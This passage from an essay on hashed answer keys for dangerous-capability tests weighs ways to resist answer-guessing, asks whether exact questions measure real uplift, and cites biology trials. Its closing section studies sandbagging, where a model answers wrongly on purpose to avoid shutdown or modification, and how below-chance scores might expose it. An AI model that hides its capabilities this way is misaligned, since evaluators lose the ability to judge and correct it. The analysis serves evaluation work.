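Using the question as salt also has two small practical drawbacks. If two tests share an identically worded question and the same hash settings, a guesser can reuse work from one test on the other. And an evaluator whose copy of the question is missing a comma will get the wrong hash for every answer. A random salt published next to each question would avoid both problems, as long as all the experts used the same one.

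### Hashing several answers together

A test maker can raise the guesser's costs relative to the evaluator's by hashing the answers to two questions together. The evaluator still computes only one hash, but with 6,000 candidates for each question, the guesser has 36 million pairs to try. If each hash takes a minute, trying them all would cost $24,000, compared with $8 for cracking the two answers separately.

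The drawback of this protection is that a model gets credit only if both answers are right. The table shows the effect of joining more answers. The last column assumes that the model has an 80% chance of knowing each answer, independently of the others.

| Answers per hash | Cost with 6,000 candidates each | With 60 each | With five each | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $0.04 | less than $0.01 | 80% |
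| 2 | $24,000 | $2.40 | $0.02 | 64% |
| 3 | $144 million | $144 | $0.08 | 51% |
| 4 | $864 billion | $8,640 | $0.42 | 41% |

Joining two answers is enough to stop a beginner, but guessing even four joined answers costs less than half a dollar if the guesser has narrowed each one to five names. Guessers with such short lists are the ones the test maker should worry about most. A guesser who already knows one answer in a pair only has to run through the list for the other. Pairing questions from different specialities helps, because the same partial expertise then doesn't shorten both lists. The test maker also has to avoid publishing a separate hash of each joined answer, since a guesser would crack those instead.

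Bursztein and Caron at Google considered the same trade-off for security questions. They estimated the effect of requiring users to give both their city of birth and their father's middle name.

| Question | Guessed within ten tries | Users who recall their answer |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 6.9% | 79% |
| Father's middle name | 14.6% | 74% |
| Both | 1% | 59% |

The combined figures are the products of the separate ones. The 1% therefore seems to describe an attacker who gets ten tries at each question. An attacker facing a single hash of both answers would need 100 guesses to cover the same combinations, so that hash would be somewhat harder to crack than the 1% implies.

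Bursztein and Caron concluded that adding questions is not a good solution, because too many users would lose access to their accounts. A wrong answer matters less in a test, where it only lowers the score, and an evaluator who knows that answers are scored in pairs can adjust for this, though the adjustment is uncertain. A model that gets 25% of the pairs right may know half of all the answers, scattered at random, or it may know both answers to a quarter of the pairs and nothing else. An evaluator who assumes the second when the first is true will underestimate the model.

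Bricman suggests a more elaborate version in which the answers to one batch of questions unlock the next. The test maker encrypts the second batch with a key made by hashing all the first answers joined together. This also hides most of the questions, which an ordinary hashmark leaves readable. However, one wrong answer or unexpected spelling locks the evaluator out of everything that follows. A model that answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time would reach the second batch only 60% of the time. If the test maker also publishes individual hashes for the first batch, a guesser can crack those answers one by one and then compute the key.

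### A server that holds a secret key

The guesser's main advantage is being able to check guesses in private for as long as they like. A test maker can prevent this by making the code depend on a secret key. Argon2 accepts an optional secret key, but publishing the key would make it useless, and withholding it would prevent honest evaluators from scoring their own models. The key therefore has to stay on a server that computes codes on request and limits the number of requests.

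The simplest server of this kind would receive the model's answer and return a code for it, but the server's operator would see every answer. With an oblivious pseudorandom function, the evaluator disguises the answer before sending it, and the server applies its key to the disguised version, so the operator can't see the original.

A common way to do this is to raise a number to a secret power. Anyone can convert a question and an answer into a number, *h*. The server has a secret number, *k*, and the test maker publishes *h*ᵏ for the right answer. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, which makes it practically impossible to work out *k* from the published values.

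1. The evaluator picks a random number *r* and sends *h*ʳ to the server.
2. The server raises this to the power *k* and returns *h*ʳᵏ.
3. The evaluator reverses the effect of *r*, which leaves *h*ᵏ, and compares it with the published code.

As a small example, suppose the prime is 23, *h* is 3, *r* is 4 and *k* is 7. The evaluator computes 3⁴ = 81 and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 12. The server computes 12⁷ and returns its remainder, 16. The evaluator then raises 16 to the third power, which cancels the fourth power in this arithmetic, and gets a remainder of 2. This matches the remainder of 3⁷, the code the test maker published. The server receives only 12, which could have come from any answer because *r* was random.

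DNA synthesis companies can already use a system of this kind, SecureDNA, to check orders against a database of hazards. Customers want their orders kept secret, and the database has to stay secret for the same reason as an answer key on dangerous topics. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), the two sides are meant to learn only how many entries match. Several servers each hold only a share of the cryptographic key.

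Query limits protect a system only if it enforces them properly. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in how the system identified who was connecting, which could let an attacker get around its limits.

Answers are hidden from the test server that encodes them, so it can't match requests to questions. An evaluator with 1,000 questions needs 1,000 requests, but a guesser could use the same number to try 1,000 answers to one question. The test maker can prevent this by using a different key for each question and requiring the evaluator to say which key they need. This reveals the question, which is public anyway, but not the answer, and the server can then limit requests for each question separately.

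A limit on requests per question has to be very low to stop a guesser with partial expertise. A limit of ten would give a beginner a 0.16% chance of finding the mineral, but a student with five candidates would be certain to find it. With a limit of one, the student has a 20% chance, as in a supervised test, but also finds out whether the guess was right. Five students with the same list, or one student with five accounts, could then try all the candidates, so the operator would have to check who is asking.

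A keyed server also loses some of the appeal of hashmarks, because evaluators depend on an operator who may refuse them access or shut the server down. If the key leaks, guessers can again check answers on their own computers. If the test maker applies a slow hash to the answer first, a leak would leave the test no weaker than an ordinary hashmark.

### What a total score gives away

Returning only a total score doesn't stop guessing either, because an attacker can change one answer at a time and watch the total. Someone who wants only one answer can leave every other question blank. The total is then one if the guess is right and zero if it is wrong, which reveals as much about that question as a separate result would. The student with five candidates therefore needs at most four submissions.

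An attacker can recover the whole key in fewer submissions by changing many answers at once. On a test with 100 true-or-false questions, changing one answer at a time takes about 100 submissions. But the total score can take any of 101 values, so each submission can reveal up to 6.7 of the key's 100 bits. In theory, as few as 16 submissions could be enough, although an attacker would probably need more in practice.

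An attacker can still use the score to check a guess if the operator rounds it. Suppose the operator rounds down to the nearest multiple of five. An attacker who knows four answers can submit those four and one guess, and leave the rest blank. The published score rises from zero to five only if the guess is right.

Bricman also considered cryptographic accumulators, which condense a set of items into a single code. A test maker could publish one code for all the correct question-answer pairs. But accumulators are designed to let people check whether an item belongs to the set, so a guesser could test each pair as before. Bricman found no way to hide the answers further while still letting people verify their knowledge.

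### Encrypted and private tests

Some test makers encrypt the answers instead of hashing them. *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer architecture, stores its answers in encrypted files, which the scoring software decrypts only in working memory. A second model can then compare replies with the correct answers, which a hash doesn't allow. But the software must have access to the key, so a determined user could presumably extract the answers. This protection is adequate for *QuArch*, where the main aim is to keep the answers out of training data, but it would not be enough for answers that are dangerous in themselves.

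*QuArch* also keeps some of its questions entirely private, and researchers must submit their model for testing on these to appear on its leaderboard. In a fully private test, a guesser can't see the questions and has no code to check guesses against. But as Truong, Wang and colleagues point out, private tests raise the problem of trust.

A third party that both sides trust can run the test. The developer provides the model, the evaluator provides the questions, and the third party reports the score and deletes everything else. Machine-learning competitions already work roughly this way when entrants submit a model and receive a score on hidden data. For the largest models, it may be easier to run the test in the developer's data centre than to move the model, but then someone has to make sure that no copies of the questions remain there. Encrypted computer memory, as in Google DeepMind's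 double-blind evaluation, lets both sides rely partly on hardware instead of people.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, may eventually reduce the need to trust a test's organiser. In 2023 Bricman speculated that developers might use such proofs to show that a particular model achieved a reported score. Zhao and colleagues have since designed a mathematics benchmark around zero-knowledge proofs so that the public doesn't have to rely on an organiser's word. These proofs prevent false reports but don't limit guessing. A proven score reveals as much about the answers as an unproven one, so the organiser still has to restrict how often anyone can take the test.

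Keeping questions private does not guarantee a fair score either. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five ways a test can become contaminated and finds that a private question set addresses only one. Another arises during a particular test run, so the test maker can't rule it out in advance, and readers depend on whoever publishes the score to disclose it. Only 13% of the documents the paper reviewed reported the elicitation budget, meaning the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. Readers of the other 87% presumably can't tell how many attempts a model had at each question.

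### Publishing one of several right answers

A test maker can also write questions with several right answers and publish only one of those answers, chosen at random. For example, a question might ask for the number of oxygen atoms in the formula of benitoite and tell the test-taker to toss a coin and add one if it lands heads. Both nine and ten are correct, but the published key contains only one.

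This makes cheating detectable. A model with perfect knowledge of the subject that hasn't seen the key will match it about half the time, because it can't predict the test maker's coin flips. On 200 such questions, such a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching 130 or more. A score that high is therefore strong evidence that the model has learned the key. The disadvantage is that scores without cheating now range only from 0% to 50% and contain more luck, so the test maker needs more questions to tell two models apart.

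The method hides very little from a person who reads the key. Someone who sees "ten" knows the real number is nine or ten, so they lack only one bit of information. If the question has several correct answers, such as "Name a blue mineral that contains barium", the key gives one of them away. Hashing the randomly chosen answer doesn't help much, because a guesser who finds the match learns the same thing. The method is useful for detecting models that trained on a harmless test, but a test maker who wants to keep the answers from people needs some other protection.

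## Whether guess-resistant questions measure dangerous capability

A high score on a guess-resistant test shows that a model knows or can work out certain exact answers. Evaluators usually want to know whether the model could help someone complete a harmful project, which also takes planning, troubleshooting and hands-on skill.

Questions with obscure, exact answers tend to ask for names, measured values and identifiers. A mineralogy test of this kind might ask for the name benitoite, its molar mass and the catalogue number of a famous specimen. It would probably not ask how to free a benitoite crystal from the white natrolite around it. Collectors do this with acid, and they have to judge how long to leave the specimen in and what to do if the crystal starts to crack. Someone could know all three answers and still lack the skill to do this without ruining the specimen.

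*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes skill, rather than knowledge, as often the main barrier for untrained people in biology. Judgement can be a barrier too, even for a model that has the knowledge. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, built 20 tasks from a laboratory's records in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent sees the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and must commit to a next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Exact questions about that knowledge would presumably have made them look more capable than they were. (The test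 is small, and what the laboratory decided may not always have been the only sensible choice.)

Real laboratory work also involves many failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built around charts and images from scientific papers may not capture this ambiguity. Guess-resistant questions leave it out because their writers deliberately remove anything ambiguous.

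A count of right answers also gives a trivial fact the same weight as a crucial one. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests of many kinds and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm.

### What a quick test is good for

There is still a good case for exact questions. A computer can mark them, so evaluators can rerun the test on every new model, and nobody can dispute whether a reply matched the key. Trials with people are far slower. A researcher who helped run an eight-week laboratory trial writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that four people took more than a year to set it up. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a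 model and planning its release.

Question tests can be expensive to make. According to the post, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the *Virology Capabilities Test* and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions unrelated to *LabBench*. Reusing the questions saves money, but it saves less if models become too good for the test within months, as they often do.

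A low score can help rule out a danger, because a model can't supply knowledge that a project requires if it lacks that knowledge itself. A high score doesn't establish the danger, since a project needs more than knowledge. Companies could use biology tests to rule out risks until early 2025, when models began to outperform experts on them. High scores on these tests are now mainly a reason for evaluators to look more closely. The METR post proposes running large trials about every six months to check what the quick tests mean, and using the quick tests on each model in between. This works only if a company can still tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

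Failing questions about obscure facts is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because few projects depend on those facts. A model that has never heard of benitoite may still give excellent advice on cleaning crystals. Ruling out dangerous capabilities this way therefore relies on a correlation between knowing obscure facts and being capable in other ways. The post mentions that many test scores seem highly correlated across fields. But the correlation might not hold for a model trained differently, such as one whose developers had filtered dangerous facts out of its training data but left general laboratory skills in.

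### How the UK AI Security Institute writes questions

The institute's writers start with a risk and look for a question that bears on it, rather than starting with questions a computer can mark. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give four rules of thumb for drafting questions. The last column of the table compares each rule with what guess resistance requires.

| Rule | What the writer should check | Fit with guess resistance |
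|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A correct answer would tell evaluators something about a particular risk | Often poor, because many obscure facts don't matter |
| Perspective | The question resembles what the person of concern would ask, including their misconceptions | Poor, because people seldom ask a chatbot for an identifier |
| Clarity | The question gives enough guidance to reach the correct answer | Good |
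| Originality | A simple web search or memorised text doesn't supply the answer | Good for calculated answers, poor for catalogued facts |

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often see writers produce "exam-like" questions that are far from real use. Asking for the name of the blue silicate of barium and titanium, benitoite, is exam-like. Someone who had just found a blue crystal in California would more likely ask whether it was a sapphire, which is what the first finders of benitoite believed they had. A good reply might suggest testing its hardness, looking at it under ultraviolet light or taking it to a museum. An expert could grade any of these replies, but no single hash could match them all.

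The institute typically collects five replies to each question and averages their grades. According to a footnote, the best reply may be more informative than the average for some risks. That would apply to an attacker who can check several guesses. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts usually grade 50 of its replies in each test to see whether the automatic grader still agrees with them. For finished tests, agreement is typically 0.75 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

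Partial credit shows whether a model is getting close, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen consider it essential to read the wrong replies to find out what limits the model. This is harder with a hashed key, because an evaluator who doesn't know the answer can't tell which wrong reply was closest to it.

Some human test-takers who were paid a basic rate per answer, plus a bonus for correct ones, typed a short wrong answer to hard questions so they could move on. If people paid to guess do the same, the answers will look harder to guess than they are.

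Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write that a full assessment would "always" combine these tests with other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised trials. Even if a model's instructions are as good as an expert's, evaluators may need separate evidence that such instructions help people do the real task.

### When questions and trials disagree

Developers and outside evaluators combine different kinds of evaluation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists the tests in three reports from spring 2025, including multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and longer written tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from mid-2026, covers four knowledge tests, three sets of multi-step computer tasks and open-ended examination by biologists.

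One of those knowledge tests, World-Class Bio, is probably the closest to what Bricman had in mind. It asks open-response questions about niche facts that only a few specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it and beat every human expert on all four knowledge tests. It also did well on practical computer work, rebuilding published biological AI tools from their papers and recovering 82% of their performance on average. But the biologists who worked with it found that it still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

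According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. The company's tests therefore now focus on a greater danger, that the model could replace rare experts. They include both automated tests and tests with people.

A question test can show less progress than a trial. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's score on the *Virology Capabilities Test* as 57%, about the same as or slightly above previous models. But in a trial of how much models help people with virology, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6.

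The clearest disagreement is in the opposite direction and comes from two studies of mid-2025 models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Only ten people answered most of the question sets, but the plausible range for the improvement, 2.63 to 6.87 times, is well above no effect.

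*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that the METR post describes. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, then had them attempt five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

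The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is therefore quite possible, but a fourfold one is unlikely.

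Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't recognise wrong advice or didn't know what to ask, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a simpler cause as well, based on the participants' conversations and notebooks. The models had often given wrong advice about which supplied pieces of DNA to join, a choice that needs no laboratory skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original study counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had requested extra pieces along with the right ones, rather like answering the mineral question with a list of names. By their last attempt, only 33 were using the right pieces, and 29 of those were also using a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded,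 which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so lack of hands-on skill probably stopped fewer people than it first seemed.

This puts some of the blame on the choice of questions rather than on their exactness. The question of which pieces to join has a definite answer that a computer can check, so a test that included such questions might have predicted part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect new trials could show a larger benefit.

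### When the question itself is dangerous

Questions taken from the real steps of a harmful project are more informative for an evaluator, but also for anyone else who reads them. Someone who was building sensitive evaluations raised this objection to Bricman's proposal and considered it a bigger problem than guessing, because the questions necessarily contain too much dangerous information even without answers.

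As a harmless example, suppose a question asks which blue mineral occurs with neptunite in white natrolite veins in San Benito County, California. A gem hunter who can't name the mineral still learns from the question where to look and what to look for. Requiring a single correct answer makes the problem worse, since writers often have to add details to exclude the alternatives.

Bricman acknowledges that a question can do harm merely by drawing attention to a topic. He cites a militant group that began working on biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said that such weapons were simple to make. Hiding the answers may make the topic more attractive, because some people will take it as a challenge.

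His remedy is to mix the sensitive questions with many less sensitive ones. Thieves who steal millions of hashed passwords can't give each one much attention, and most of the accounts are worth little. A large test in which only a few questions matter might similarly waste an attacker's time. The builder of sensitive evaluations also thought such mixing necessary, but only if readers had no clear way to tell which questions mattered. A reader with partial expertise might be able to tell. The builder added that many questions would be unsafe to publish among any realistic number of others, and preferred that a trusted third party run the test privately.

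Dilution also makes the score less informative. In Bricman's example, 10% of a test's questions are high-stakes. A model could score 90% and miss every one of them, or score 10% and get them all right. Any score from 10% to 90% is compatible with getting all or none of the high-stakes questions right. We can be sure of more than that only when the score falls outside that range. A model that scores 95%, for instance, must have answered at least half of them correctly.

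Bricman calls the extreme cases extremely unlikely, which is true if mistakes fall at random. On a test of 100 questions with ten high-stakes ones, a model that makes ten random mistakes has about a 1 in 17 trillion chance of missing exactly those ten. But mistakes may not be random if developers have trained the model to refuse dangerous questions or have removed dangerous material from its training data. Such a model may fail the high-stakes questions and get nearly all the others right.

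An evaluator who runs the test privately can solve this by scoring the high-stakes questions separately. With a public hashmark, people score their own models, so they would have to be told which questions are high-stakes, and that would undo the dilution.

### What a low score can hide

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, and it corrects scores for refusals when comparing models. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen likewise distinguish a model's accuracy on all questions from its accuracy on those it attempts. A model that answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 60 scores 30% overall but 75% on the questions it attempted.

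Evaluators can count refusals, but they can't easily recognise a deliberately wrong answer. Bricman discusses a model that conceals what it knows to avoid being shut down or changed, and accepts that a hashmark can't ensure honesty.

Suppose a test has 100 mineral questions and the model must type each mineral's name. A model that knows nothing and picks names at random from the full list of minerals has a 98% chance of scoring zero. A model that knows every answer but deliberately answers them all wrong also scores zero, so a score of zero can't distinguish the two.

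On a 100-question test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 right by luck, and would get ten or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A model that avoids the right answers can easily score that low, but it has to recognise them first. A score far below chance is therefore evidence of hidden knowledge.

A score below chance is limited evidence that a model is hiding knowledge. A model that is hiding knowledge can avoid such a score by choosing options at random, which yields about 25%. An honest model can also score below chance if the wrong options reflect common misconceptions, or if the test maker kept only questions that similar models had answered wrongly. An evaluator could check for concealment by asking some questions both with and without answer options. This takes little extra work in a private test, but in a public hashmark, anyone could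 find the answers to those questions by hashing each printed option.
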